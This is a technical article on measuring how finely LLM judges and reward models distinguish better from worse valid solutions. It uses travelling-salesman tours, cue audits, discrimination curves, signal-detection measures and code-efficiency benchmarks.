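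Using model-written solutions can also favor judges from the same model family. Tang and colleagues first generated their conversations with GPT-5.5, which then ranked second of 21 judges. When they regenerated them with Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 fell to seventh and Opus 4.7 rose from eleventh to third, while the other 19 judges kept almost the same order. Their pairs contained a deliberate flaw, so the effect on error-free pairs could be smaller or larger. Drawing candidates from several model families, or only from families with no model among the judges, avoids the problem.

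Archives of human work can provide sets of solutions that vary in quality. *Understanding Human-like Solutions in Combinatorial Optimization via Learning and Search* (2026) uses between 92 and 207 human tours for each travelling salesman problem. The average tour was 6.2% longer than the optimum with 10 cities and 11.0% longer with 24, while the best human tours were at most 0.3% longer on average. A tester could use such a collection to find pairs with most quality gaps of practical interest, without altering any tours.

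### A six-city example and its shortcut

Suppose six cities lie at the points of a grid two rows high and three columns wide, one unit apart, and the cost is straight-line distance. The tour around the edge has length 6 and is optimal. The tester adds two worse tours, each returning to its start:

| Tour | Length | Optimality gap |
|---|---|---|
| (0,0), (1,0), (2,0), (2,1), (1,1), (0,1) | 6.00 | 0% |
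| (0,0), (1,0), (2,1), (2,0), (1,1), (0,1) | 6.83 | 13.8% |
| (0,0), (2,0), (1,0), (2,1), (1,1), (0,1) | 7.41 | 23.6% |

In the 6.83 tour, the leg from (1,0) to (2,1) crosses the leg from (2,0) to (1,1). No optimal tour can contain such a crossing. Bertagnon and Gavanelli (2026), in *Enhanced Filtering Algorithms for the Euclidean Traveling Salesperson Problem*, give the proof of this result, which dates from 1956. Reversing the stretch of the tour between the two crossing legs replaces them with two legs that don't cross. The new legs are always shorter in total, because each directly joins two points that the old legs connected through the crossing point. Here the change replaces two diagonals of length 1.41 with two sides of length 1 and restores the optimal tour.

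The 7.41 tour has no crossing legs, but its first leg, from (0,0) to (2,0), passes over the city at (1,0). Bertagnon and Gavanelli prove that an optimal tour can't do that either, unless all the cities lie on one line.

All six cities lie on the outer boundary of the grid, so the optimal tour, which runs around the edge, is the only one of the 60 possible tours without a crossing or a passed-over city. A judge could therefore pick the optimum in all 59 pairs that contain it by rejecting any tour with either fault, without estimating any lengths.

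Pairing the two worse tours exposes a judge that uses a cruder version of the shortcut, looking only for an X. This judge would prefer the 7.41 tour to the 6.83 tour, even though the 7.41 tour is longer by 9.8% of the optimum.

One remedy is to add cities inside the boundary, which allows inferior tours without crossings. Put a seventh city at (0.5, 0.5). A crossing-free tour must still visit the six outer cities in order around the edge, so it can only fit the new city between two neighbours. There are six ways to do this:

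| The new city comes between | Length | Optimality gap |
|---|---|---|
| (0,0) and (1,0), or (0,0) and (0,1), or (0,1) and (1,1) | 6.41 | 0% |
| (1,0) and (2,0), or (1,1) and (2,1) | 7.29 | 13.6% |
| (2,0) and (2,1) | 8.16 | 27.3% |

None of these tours crosses itself or passes over a city. The judge can still look for long legs, but that amounts to roughly estimating length. The graded set also includes four pairs of different but equally good tours, three pairs at length 6.41 and one at 7.29.

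Another remedy is to give the evaluator distances without a map. The travelling salesman problems in *Forge* (2026), a study of training models on hard optimisation problems, use a table of random distances between cities, so there are no visible crossings. But the evaluator then can't use spatial reasoning either, and only has to add up distances. Random distances also need not resemble real ones, since the direct trip between two cities may be longer than a detour through a third. Road distances are more realistic, but Bertagnon and Gavanelli exclude road networks from their results because crossings there can be unavoidable.

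Whether the crossing shortcut is a flaw in the test is debatable. *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* (2021) defines an artifact as a feature that correlates with the right answer in the dataset but not in the task the dataset represents. Crossings don't fit this definition, because they are a sign of waste on every map with straight-line distances. But spotting them may be of little use on the routes people actually propose. *Learn Global and Optimize Local* (2021), a study of delivery routing, cites earlier experiments suggesting that people avoid crossings when they draw tours. A judge that relied on crossings could therefore do well on tours made by random swaps and poorly on human ones.

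### Pairs without the optimum

The seven-city example also shows why some pairs should contain two suboptimal solutions. The optimal 6.41 tour and the 7.29 tour differ by 13.6% of the optimum, and so do the 7.29 and 8.16 tours. A judge that computes or remembers the optimal tour and picks whichever option matches it will always succeed on the first pair but have to guess on the second. If every pair contained the optimum, this judge would appear to discriminate perfectly at every gap. By comparing accuracy on the two kinds of pair at the same gap, the tester can measure how much of a judge's success comes from recognising the optimum.

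Middle-ranked solutions can also serve as either the better or the worse solution in a pair. The 7.29 tour, for example, is worse than the 6.41 tour and better than the 8.16 tour. If the tester uses each such solution equally often in both roles, no trait of that solution alone can indicate the right answer. The best and worst solutions in a graded set can't be balanced in this way, so the test should not rely mainly on them.

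### Removing other cues

Many cues come from the way a solution is written. Moon, Hwang and colleagues measured several of them in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (2025). They removed the comments from archived human-written programs and asked six language models whether each program was correct, before and after edits that left its behaviour unchanged. Adding the comment "correct code" to incorrect Python programs reduced Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy on them from 80.7% to 65.3%. A comment that described the wrong task reduced GPT-4o's accuracy on correct Java programs from 86.5% to 59.8%. Random variable names and functions that never run also changed the models' verdicts.

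These models are now old, and the question was about correctness, not speed. But newer judges also respond to irrelevant cues. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* found that LLM judges from 2026 marked down the better of two responses when it had an invented citation or an emotional tone.

Evidence on whether LLM judges favor longer answers is mixed. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tested fifteen judges and found a strong preference for longer answers in cheap models and none in frontier ones. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* found that verbosity affected its LLM judges more than its typed decision models. A tester can't assume that either result holds for a new judge.

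For routes and schedules, it is safest to extract the solution from the surrounding text and reprint it in a standard form. This removes claims such as "this route is optimal", the names of algorithms and solvers, and differences in layout. For example, every tour can start at city 1 and go next to the lower-numbered of its two neighbours. Two tours of the same cities then have the same number of entries, so evaluators can't use length to judge which is better.

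Programs are harder to standardise. The tester can strip comments, apply one formatter and rename variables and functions by a fixed scheme, so that no function is called "greedy_search" or "fast_version". But a faster program may need more lines, and padding the slower one would introduce a new cue. It is better to choose pairs so that the longer program is faster half the time. Plans pose a similar problem when the worse plan contains redundant actions.

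Correcting the verdicts afterwards is much less reliable. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* shows that comparisons alone can't separate a judge's preference for quality from its preference for a style of presentation. If better solutions are always longer, a judge that favors quality and one that favors length give the same verdicts. Someone testing judges on valid solutions knows the true objective values, so they can include pairs in which the better solution is shorter.

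### Checking with a trivial classifier

To check for remaining cues, the tester can train a simple classifier on surface features alone, without the information needed to judge quality. If the classifier picks the better solution more often than chance, an evaluator could do the same without comparing their quality.

An early example is *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), which examined benchmarks where a system reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. A basic text classifier that saw only the second sentence was right far more often than it would have been by always choosing the most common label.

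*Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) provides a template for auditing pairs. It examines TruthfulQA, a benchmark with 790 pairs of true and false answers to questions about common misconceptions. A classifier that used six features of each answer's text, including its length, hedging words and number of negations, labelled 68.9% of the answers correctly without seeing the questions. Removing the negation count, the most important feature, lowered accuracy to 62.5%. On another benchmark, HaluEval QA, the classifier separated true from false answers almost perfectly because the false ones averaged 11.2 words and the true ones 2.3.

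For pairs of valid solutions, the tester can adapt the method as follows. Compute the features of both solutions, such as characters, lines, digits and the frequency of words like "optimal", and subtract one set from the other to get a list of differences, d. Then fit a logistic regression:

P(first solution is better) = 1 / (1 + exp(−w · d))

where w holds one weight per feature. The formula has no constant term, because the better solution comes first half the time. The tester fits the weights on most of the tasks and measures accuracy on the rest, rotating until every task has served as test data. All pairs from one task must stay together. Otherwise the same solution may appear in both training and test data, a form of leakage that *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026), an audit of a fake-news dataset, also warns about.

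Accuracy should be close to 50%. With 200 independent test pairs, chance alone can produce accuracies from about 43% to 57%. For a more exact comparison, the tester can repeat the analysis many times, each time shuffling the quality values among the solutions to each task, and count how often the accuracy is at least as high as the original.

If the classifier succeeds, testing each feature separately shows where the leak is. *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors* (2026) did this with 27 features, such as punctuation and word length. It also shows why one set of features is not enough. In two collections of abstracts, formatting barely distinguished human from machine text, but a classifier based on vocabulary separated them almost perfectly.

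A tester who generates solutions by program can usually remove the cause of the leak and build new pairs. A tester with a fixed collection can instead remove the pairs that contribute most to the leak. Namjoo and colleagues did this one pair at a time, refitting the classifier after each removal and restoring pairs that turned out to be harmless. The classifier's accuracy was 52.2% on the 476 of 790 pairs they kept, compared with about 69% on random subsets of the same size. After removing pairs, the tester has to rebalance the gap ranges, since the removed pairs may come mostly from one range.

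A classifier that scores at chance rules out only cues in the features it used. Namjoo and colleagues add that a check based on the answers alone can miss cues that appear only in combination with the question. Crossings are one such cue. If the tester numbers the six cities at random, the list of numbers in a tour gives no clue to its quality, and the set passes the surface check. A judge that also has the map can still find the optimum by looking for crossings. The tester should therefore run a second baseline that counts crossings and passed-over cities, and report its accuracy beside the evaluator's.

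Namjoo and colleagues also wrote 131 new pairs in which the false answer had the surface features typical of true ones. A classifier built on the language model Llama 3.2 3B and trained on all of TruthfulQA chose the true answer in only 26.7% of these pairs, compared with 63.4% of pairs written without regard to these features. A tester can include similar pairs of routes, such as the 6.83 and 7.41 tours, in which the better route has the crossing. If an evaluator does much worse on these than on other pairs with the same quality gap, it is probably relying on crossings instead of length.

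## Turning verdicts into a curve of accuracy against quality gap

Once an evaluator has judged all the pairs, the tester can calculate its accuracy in each gap range and plot it against the quality gap to get the discrimination curve. The curve usually starts near 50%, where the two solutions are so close in quality that the evaluator is guessing, and rises as the gap widens.

The threshold gap is the smallest gap at which the evaluator reaches a chosen accuracy, usually 75%. The convention comes from psychophysics, the study of how well people notice physical differences. In *Learning to Observe*, Dolhasz, Harvey and Williams (2019) used it to find how much brighter or darker an object in a photograph must become before people notice. They chose 75% because it is midway between guessing and perfect accuracy.

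### Deriving the curve

Suppose the evaluator's impression of each solution's quality equals the true quality plus a random error. The errors on the two solutions are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation s, in the same units as the gap. The evaluator picks the solution that gives the better impression.

If the true qualities differ by d, the two impressions differ by d on average. The variances of independent errors add up, so the difference has variance 2s² and standard deviation s√2. The evaluator is right whenever the difference favours the better solution, which happens with probability

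accuracy(d) = Φ(d / (s√2))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. At a gap of zero, accuracy is Φ(0), or 50%. Since Φ(0.674) is 75%, the threshold gap is 0.674 × √2 × s, or about 0.95s.

For example, an evaluator whose errors have a standard deviation of 5% of the optimum has a threshold gap of 4.8%. It is right 56% of the time at a gap of 1%, 76% at 5%, 92% at 10% and more than 99% at 20%.

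The formula is a special case of a model that the psychologist L. L. Thurstone published in 1927. *Optimal Pairwise Comparison Procedures for Subjective Evaluation* (2025) gives a version in which each item has its own error:

P(i beats j) = Φ((μᵢ − μⱼ) / √(σᵢ² + σⱼ²))

where μ is an item's average perceived quality and σ the standard deviation of its error. The main alternative is the Bradley-Terry model, 1 / (1 + exp(−(sᵢ − sⱼ))), where sᵢ and sⱼ are the two items' scores. It replaces the normal curve with a logistic one, and accuracy reaches 75% when the scores differ by ln 3, or about 1.1. The choice matters little in practice. According to *Bayesian Paired-Comparison with the bpcs Package* (2021), the two models give nearly identical estimates.

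Verdicts show only the spread of the difference between the two impressions, not the error on each solution. If the errors are correlated, they partly cancel. For example, when two routes share most of their legs, a mistake about a shared leg affects both impressions equally. With a correlation of 0.5, the spread of the difference falls from s√2 to s, and the threshold gap falls from 0.95s to 0.67s.

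A person may judge the same pair differently on another day, but an LLM judge may repeat the same wrong verdict every time. In that case its errors vary from pair to pair, and asking again adds no information. Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, measured how much of a judge's inconsistency comes from the wording of the prompt, the order of the solutions, and the randomness of each call. They lowered the temperature, which controls this randomness, from 1 to 0 for the model Qwen3.6-27B. The chance that two identical calls disagreed fell from 35% to 0.6%, but the part of the inconsistency due to wording rose almost fivefold. A tester with a fixed budget will therefore usually learn more from new pairs than from repeated calls. The tester can also check the effect of wording by using several prompts equally often at every gap.

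### Lapses and a preference for one position

Some errors have nothing to do with the gap. A person loses concentration, or a model mixes up the labels of the two solutions. If the evaluator guesses on a share 2λ of the pairs, half of those guesses are wrong, and its accuracy can't rise above 1 − λ:

accuracy(d) = λ + (1 − 2λ) Φ(d / (s√2))

Here λ is the lapse rate, the error rate that remains however wide the gap is. With a lapse rate of 5%, the evaluator in the example above has a threshold gap of 5.4% instead of 4.8%, although it perceives quality as well as before. With a lapse rate of 25% or more, its accuracy never exceeds 75%. Some researchers define the lapse rate as 2λ. In *Psychophysics with children*, for instance, one error in 16 very easy trials corresponds to a lapse rate of 12.5%, not 6.25%.

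The tester estimates the lapse rate λ along with s when fitting the curve. *Enhancing simulations with intra-subject variability for improved psychophysical assessments* fixes accuracy at 50% for identical items and lets the lapse rate vary between 0 and 0.1. It cites evidence that this reduces the bias from occasional lapses.

An observer with low sensitivity can fail on even the easiest pairs in a test if those pairs aren't easy enough, so *Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration* counts as lapses only the errors that remain once the curve has levelled off. The tester therefore needs some pairs with very wide gaps. In *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments*, Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk (2017) recommend leaving out obvious comparisons, because unanimous verdicts don't show how far apart two items are. But they use verdicts to estimate unknown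 quality, mostly of images. A tester who already knows the quality can include a few obvious pairs to find the ceiling.

Order bias needs a separate term. Let x be the quality of the first solution minus that of the second, so that x is positive when the first is better. If the evaluator gives the first solution a head start of b, then

P(evaluator picks the first) = λ + (1 − 2λ) Φ((x + b) / (s√2))

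Suppose the evaluator with s = 5% and no lapses gives whichever solution comes first a head start of b = 5%. At a gap of 10%, it is right 98% of the time when the better solution comes first and 76% when it comes second. The average is 87%, compared with 92% without the bias, and the threshold gap rises from 4.8% to about 6%. Showing each pair in both orders keeps the bias from favouring either solution, but doesn't restore the lost accuracy. The tester can separate the effect of the bias from that of noise only by estimating b.

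Earlier pairs can also influence a person's later verdicts, and these effects can be mistaken for lapses (*Trial-history biases in evidence accumulation can give rise to apparent lapses*). Randomizing the order of pairs separately for each person reduces this risk. An LLM judge avoids the problem if it sees each pair in a new conversation.

### Ties, sensitivity and the decision criterion

Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk recommend making people choose one of the two options, because ties complicate the analysis. But without ties, an evaluator must state a preference even between two copies of the same route. A tester who wants to know whether the evaluator invents preferences has to allow ties, and then deal with evaluators that use them too often or never.

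Suppose the evaluator states a preference only if its two impressions differ by more than t. Leaving out lapses and order bias,

share right = Φ((d − t) / (s√2))

share wrong = Φ((−d − t) / (s√2))

and the remaining verdicts are ties. The table applies these formulas to the evaluator with s = 5%, at three values of t.

| Difference required (t) | Right at a 5% gap | Wrong at a 5% gap | Tie at a 5% gap | Right, ties excluded | Preference between equal solutions | Threshold gap |
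|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76% | 24% | 0% | 76% | 100% | 4.8% |
| 5% | 50% | 8% | 42% | 86% | 48% | 9.8% |
| 10% | 24% | 2% | 74% | 93% | 16% | 14.8% |

The evaluator perceives quality equally well in all three rows, yet every other figure changes. From top to bottom, it seems to get worse if the tester counts ties as errors and better if the tester leaves them out.

Signal-detection theory separates the two things that the table mixes. Sensitivity is how well an evaluator separates better from worse, which here depends on s. The decision criterion is how much evidence it requires before it states a preference, which here is t. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, give the standard formulas:

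d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½ (z(H) + z(FA))

where d′ is sensitivity, c is the criterion and z is the inverse of Φ. H, the hit rate, is the share of real signals that the observer reports, and FA, the false-alarm rate, is the share of cases without a signal in which it reports one anyway.

To apply these formulas to pairs with a 5% gap, the tester counts each correct preference as a hit. The false-alarm rate is half the share of equal-quality pairs on which the evaluator states a preference, since about half of those preferences would go to each solution. With these rates, d′ is 0.71 in all three rows, while c rises from −0.35 to 0.35 and then 1.06. The tester can therefore recover an evaluator's sensitivity even if the evaluator often declares ties, provided the test includes enough equal-quality pairs.

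How the tester combines repeated verdicts also affects measured accuracy. Feng and colleagues collected four verdicts on each item, two in each order, and took the majority. Lowering the temperature produced more two-against-two splits in Qwen. Counting these splits as no answer instead of settling them by a coin toss changed the estimated effect of temperature on accuracy by 9.84 percentage points.

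### Reward models

The tester can count the solution that a reward model scores higher as the verdict, then plot the model's curve as for any other evaluator. A tie occurs only when the two scores are exactly equal.

The scores also contain information that verdicts lack. Suppose a reward model's score rises by k for each unit of quality, and the rest of the score is a constant for the task plus an error with standard deviation e. The constant cancels when both solutions belong to the same task, so

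accuracy(d) = Φ(kd / (e√2))

This is the earlier formula with s = e/k. If the score rises by k = 0.02 for each 1% of quality and the errors have a standard deviation of e = 0.1, then s is 5% and the threshold gap is again 4.8%. Multiplying every score by ten changes neither s nor the threshold gap, because k and e both grow tenfold. A wide margin between two scores therefore doesn't by itself show that an evaluator discriminates well.

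The tester can estimate k and e by fitting a line to the scores and true qualities within each task. This needs fewer pairs because it uses the size of each difference, not just its direction. It works only if scores rise roughly linearly with quality, which the tester can easily check by comparing the result with the curve from the verdicts.

Developers often train reward models with the Bradley-Terry formula, so that a score margin of 1.1 means a 75% chance that a person would prefer the higher-scoring answer. But a model that predicts preferences with the right confidence may still be wrong about which of two routes is shorter. The tester can check this by counting how often the better solution got the higher score among all pairs with a margin near 1.1.

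The tester can also create ties by treating any margin below some limit as no preference. Raising the limit makes the criterion stricter without affecting sensitivity, because the scores stay the same. Making a prompted judge's criterion stricter may also change its sensitivity.

### A worked example with invented figures

Suppose an evaluator must choose one solution from each pair, with 200 pairs at each of five quality gaps. The verdicts in this table are invented. The last column gives the number of independent pairs needed to distinguish the accuracy in that row from chance.

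| Quality gap | Right out of 200 | Accuracy | 95% interval | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 104 | 52% | 45–59% | about 4,900 |
| 2% | 112 | 56% | 49–63% | about 540 |
| 5% | 134 | 67% | 60–74% | about 65 |
| 10% | 160 | 80% | 74–86% | about 20 |
| 20% | 184 | 92% | 88–96% | about 10 |

Accuracy rises from 67% at a 5% gap to 80% at a 10% gap, and it reaches 75% after 8 of those 13 points, a fraction of 0.615. Because the gaps roughly double from one level to the next, the tester interpolates on their logarithms, which puts the threshold at 5% × 2^0.615, or about 7.7%. Interpolating on the gaps themselves would give 8.1%. The choice between the two methods hardly matters, because the 95% interval for the threshold runs from about 6.1% to 9.6% if the pairs are independent.

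The fit uses all five levels. Without a lapse rate, the best fit has s = 9.4% and a threshold gap of 8.9%. Adding a lapse rate gives s = 7.1%, a lapse rate of about 6% and a threshold gap of 7.9%. Both curves pass close to all five points, and there are too few data to choose between them. At a gap of 50%, the curve without a lapse rate predicts almost 100% accuracy and the other predicts 94%, so 200 more pairs at that gap would be enough to decide.

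A smooth curve can also misrepresent how an evaluator responds. Dong and colleagues asked 44 open language models whether using a tool would help in a physical situation, such as running a humidifier in a very dry room. They gave each question an evidence score from −3 to +3 and fitted a logistic curve to each model's rate of Yes answers. The models responded to the sign of the evidence but not its size. No model said Yes reliably more often at +3 than at +1, and a simple step function predicted new answers as well as the curve did. For 9 of the 21 models whose criterion they could locate well, the Yes rate never reached one half, although the fitted curve crossed it. A report should therefore show the measured accuracies beside the curve, and give a threshold gap only if those accuracies reach 75%.

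In *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) fit the curve with isotonic regression, which assumes only that accuracy never falls as the quality gap widens. They read the threshold from the fitted curve.

### How many pairs, and how many tasks

The last column of the table comes from a standard formula. To distinguish a true accuracy p from 50% in 80% of tests, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the tester needs about

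n = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5)]²

independent pairs. For p = 52%, this gives about 4,900. With only 200 pairs, a test would detect such an evaluator's slight advantage less than 10% of the time. A result of 52% on 200 pairs therefore does not show that an evaluator is blind to gaps of 1%. Halving the distance from 50% roughly quadruples the number of pairs, which makes the left end of the curve the most expensive part to measure.

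The formula assumes that the pairs are independent, but an evaluator that misreads one delivery map will probably get several pairs from that map wrong. Suppose each of 40 tasks contributes five pairs at a given gap, and the correlation between verdicts on the same task is 0.2. The 200 pairs then carry as much information as 200 / (1 + 4 × 0.2), or about 111, independent pairs. At that rate, the number of pairs needed rises from 4,900 to about 8,800. Showing a pair in both orders doesn't double the sample, because the two verdicts aren't independent either.

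Resampling by task, a form of bootstrapping, takes this into account. The tester draws tasks at random from the test, with replacement, until the sample has as many tasks as the test. Each draw includes all of that task's verdicts, at every gap and in both orders, and a task drawn twice counts twice. The tester then recalculates the curve and the threshold gap, and repeats the procedure a thousand times or more. The middle 95% of the resulting thresholds form the interval. If some resampled curves never reach 75%, the tester should report an interval with no upper end.

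With human evaluators, verdicts from the same person are also related. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012) notes that independence is a doubtful assumption when each person judges all the pairs. The tester can resample people as well as tasks, and should plot each person's curve before pooling the verdicts. If half the people always choose correctly and the other half always guess, the pooled accuracy is 75% at every gap, although each person's accuracy is either 100% or 50%.

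Resampling fails when every verdict is correct, because every resample is also perfect and the interval has no width. Usami and colleagues had this problem with 20 correct verdicts out of 20, so they used the Wilson interval, which is based on the number of verdicts and puts the lower limit at 84%. But that interval treats the verdicts as independent, so it is probably too narrow.

### Why one average is not enough

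The average accuracy in the invented example is 69.4% because each gap size has the same number of pairs. If 80% of the pairs had gaps of 1% or 2% and the rest were split equally among the other three gap sizes, the same evaluator would score 59%. If 80% had gaps of 10% or 20%, it would score about 80%. Average accuracies from two tests are comparable only if the tests have the same mix of gaps.

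Even on the same pairs, very different evaluators can have the same average. Another evaluator might score 50%, 51%, 62%, 85% and 99% at the five gaps. Its average would also be 69.4%, and its threshold gap would be slightly lower, at about 7.4%. It would be better at weeding out bad routes but worse at choosing among good ones.

### Measuring false preferences in three LLM judges

Usami and colleagues applied much of this method to three open models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B. They treat a judge as a measuring instrument. In a light sensor, "dark current" is the signal produced in complete darkness, and they use the term for preferences that a judge states when there is nothing to compare.

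They measured dark current with pairs of empty answers, pairs of answers containing only spaces, and pairs of identical ordinary answers, for which the correct verdict is always a tie. In another 60 equal-quality pairs, the two answers covered the same points in different words.

The graded set has ten tasks, each with a checklist of five required elements. The lowest answer to each task contains none of them, and each higher answer keeps everything in the one below and adds one element. There are 50 pairs that differ by one element and fewer at each wider gap, down to ten pairs that differ by five. The answers to each task have similar lengths. The judges saw every pair in both orders and could declare a tie.

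The worse answer in these pairs always lacks something the task requires, so it is not a valid solution. An evaluator that only detects omissions could get every pair right. The study therefore shows how the method works and how judges treat equal answers, but not whether judges can rank valid answers.

| | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference between blank or identical answers | 66.7% | 0% | 0% |
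| Preference between equal-quality answers | 100% | 99.2% | 25.8% |
| – same answer chosen in both orders | 3.3% | 45.0% | 0% |
| – same position chosen in both orders | 96.7% | 53.3% | 8.3% |
| – preference in one order, tie in the other | 0% | 1.7% | 35.0% |
| Right at one step | 61.0% | 100% | 94.0% |
| Right at five steps | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Threshold gap | 4 steps | at most 1 step | at most 1 step |

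The second row gives the share of verdicts that state a preference, and the three rows below it give shares of pairs. The share of verdicts equals the first two shares of pairs plus half the third. For Qwen2.5-32B, that is 0% + 8.3% + 17.5% = 25.8%.

The split shows that similar totals can have different causes. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B almost always stated a preference between equal answers. Llama nearly always chose the same position in both orders, so its preferences reveal almost nothing about the answers. Qwen2.5-14B chose the same answer in both orders on 45% of the pairs, so it was reacting to something in the wording. Usami and colleagues point out that this is a fault only if the judge is not supposed to assess wording.

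Qwen2.5-14B also invented preferences without missing real differences. It almost never declared a tie between equal answers, but it was right on every pair with a real difference. Llama's 61% accuracy at one step is harder to interpret because averaging over both orders mixes its ability to see the difference with its strong preference for a position. Even the smallest step was too easy for the two Qwen models, so the test could not locate their thresholds. To do that, a test needs some gaps at which every evaluator scores below 75%.

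### Whether a stricter prompt changes only the criterion

Usami and colleagues then gave Qwen2.5-32B a stricter prompt, telling it to declare a tie whenever two answers differed only in wording, style or length. Its false preferences between equal answers fell from 25.8% to zero. But at a gap of one step, its share of correct verdicts fell from 94% to 50%. The correct verdicts it lost all became ties, and it never chose the worse answer under either prompt. At five steps, it was still right every time.

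Usami and colleagues call the share of correct verdicts "target sensitivity". Ties lower this share, so it depends on the criterion as well as on sensitivity as defined here. In the earlier table, it fell from 76% to 24% while sensitivity stayed the same.

The first version of the paper, from June 2026, concluded that prompting changes the judge's criterion, or how much evidence it demands before picking a winner, but not its resolution, or how well it can tell the answers apart. The results fit that explanation, because a judge that only demands more evidence will turn its least certain correct verdicts into ties. A later version withdraws the claim that the criterion changed without a loss of resolution. It also treats the task, rather than the single verdict, as the sampling unit, and the study has only ten tasks.

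The later version is right to withdraw it, because a test without any wrong choices can't show how sensitive a judge is. In the model above, sensitivity at a given gap is half the difference between z(share right) and z(share wrong), which is infinite when the share wrong is zero. With no wrong choices in 100 verdicts, the true rate of wrong choices could still be anything up to about 3.7%, even if the verdicts were independent. Sensitivity at one step was therefore at least 1.7 under the original prompt and at least 0.9 under the strict one, with no upper limit on either, so it may have fallen, risen or stayed the same under the strict prompt. The five-step pairs don't help, because both prompts gave perfect results there.

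To settle the question, a tester would need to use quality gaps narrow enough that the judge sometimes chooses wrongly under both prompts, or ask the judge after each tie which solution it would pick if it had to. If the strict prompt changed only the criterion, the forced choices should be equally accurate under both prompts.

The later version also includes a small study of program code, covering 32 tasks, in which a strict prompt did not visibly reduce accuracy. Under both a neutral and a strict prompt, Qwen3.8 correctly declared a tie on every pair of working programs that did the same thing. On unequal pairs, which set a working program against a faulty one, it picked the working program 92% of the time under either prompt. Under the neutral prompt, displaying a third program that could not win lowered correct ties from 100% to 86% and raised correct choices from 92% to 98%. Another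 model, gpt-oss, made no errors under any of these conditions.

Other experiments show that some interventions mainly shift a judge's criterion, while others also change its sensitivity. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) compared 60 ways of setting up a judge that classifies single answers. More detailed prompts made the judges stricter, while accuracy stayed similar. Dong and colleagues adjusted the internal activations of several models, then trained the models to imitate the adjusted versions. Both methods shifted the criterion without significantly changing sensitivity. Training models on the correct answers instead raised sensitivity and also shifted the criterion.

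Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, expected temperature to shift only the criterion, as changing the rewards for right and wrong answers does in experiments with people. In 168,000 trials with three models answering factual questions, raising the temperature shifted the criterion but also made the models' confidence a better guide to which of their answers were correct. Cacioli's explanation is that people in those experiments judge a fixed item, whereas temperature changes the answer that the model generates and then rates. An LLM judge comparing two fixed solutions is closer to the human case, but any reasoning it writes before its verdict still varies with temperature. A tester should therefore measure the whole curve again, including the equal-quality pairs, after changing a judge's prompt or settings.

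## Establishing which of two correct programs is more efficient

A program's running time depends on the input, the processor, the compiler, and whatever else the computer is doing. A program that stores intermediate results may finish sooner than one that recalculates them, but it uses more memory. One correct program can therefore be called more efficient than another only for a stated measure, workload and machine.

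### What each measure captures

Wall-clock time is the time between the start and end of a run. It measures how long users wait, but it includes delays caused by other work on the computer. *EffiBench* (2024), an early benchmark of code efficiency, says its absolute figures can be expected to change with the environment. Readings vary even on one platform. For *PerfArena*, which ranks language models by the speed, memory use and energy consumption of their code, Rua, Mersha and colleagues (2026) submitted programs five times each to the programming site LeetCode, which accepted 1,268 of them every time. The slowest reading was 1.26 times the fastest for the median program and 8.5 times the fastest in the worst case.

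Noise of this size can make the labels wrong. If the logarithms of the readings are roughly normal, a ratio of 1.26 between the extremes of five readings implies a standard deviation of about 10%. A program that is 10% slower than another would look slower in only about 75% of comparisons of one run each, so even a perfect evaluator would score only about 75% against those labels. Averaging 25 runs of each program would cut the labelling errors to fewer than one in 1,000, but only if the noise is independent between runs.

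Rua and colleagues switched to a dedicated machine. On the LeetCode problems, they called each program repeatedly for about half a second before timing it, because some languages compile code while it runs. They then timed further calls for about a second. They fed every result into a checksum, because a compiler may otherwise remove calculations whose results are never used.

An instruction count is the number of machine instructions the processor executes, read from a hardware counter. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Language Models for Efficient Code Generation*, used it to build EvalPerf, a benchmark of 121 Python tasks. They report that the count varies by at most a few hundred between repeated runs, in computations that can take billions of instructions. CodePrefBench also labels its pairs by instruction count. But an instruction that waits for data from main memory can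 take hundreds of times as long as an addition, so the program with fewer instructions is sometimes slower. The count also doesn't reflect the time saved by spreading work over several processor cores.

A simulator such as gem5 imitates a processor in software and reports how many clock ticks a program would take on it. The simulation can include memory delays, and other testers can reproduce the result. Liu and colleagues point out that simulation is often much slower than running the program, doesn't necessarily match real hardware, and is awkward to set up for languages such as Python.

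Peak memory is the most memory a program occupies at any moment, and it determines whether the program fits on a phone or a small server. It varies less than running time. Across the five LeetCode submissions, a program's largest reading was never more than 1.07 times its smallest. However, a brief spike counts as much as sustained use, and the reading often includes the memory the language itself needs. If the language needs 30 MB, two programs whose data take 1 MB and 3 MB register as 31 MB and 33 MB, so a threefold difference looks like 6%.

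Qing, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *EffiBench-X*, also measure memory over time:

A = ∫₀ᵀ M(t) dt

where M(t) is the memory in use at time t and T is the total running time. They take a reading every 0.1 milliseconds and add up the area under the curve. This reflects the cost of occupying a shared server, but it can disagree with peak memory, as two invented programs show:

| | Time | Peak memory | Memory over time |
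|---|---|---|---|
| Program A, steady at 100 MB | 2.0 s | 100 MB | 200 MB·s |
| Program B, steady at 300 MB | 0.5 s | 300 MB | 150 MB·s |

Program B is better on two measures and program A on the third. An evaluator could defend either choice unless the tester names the measure.

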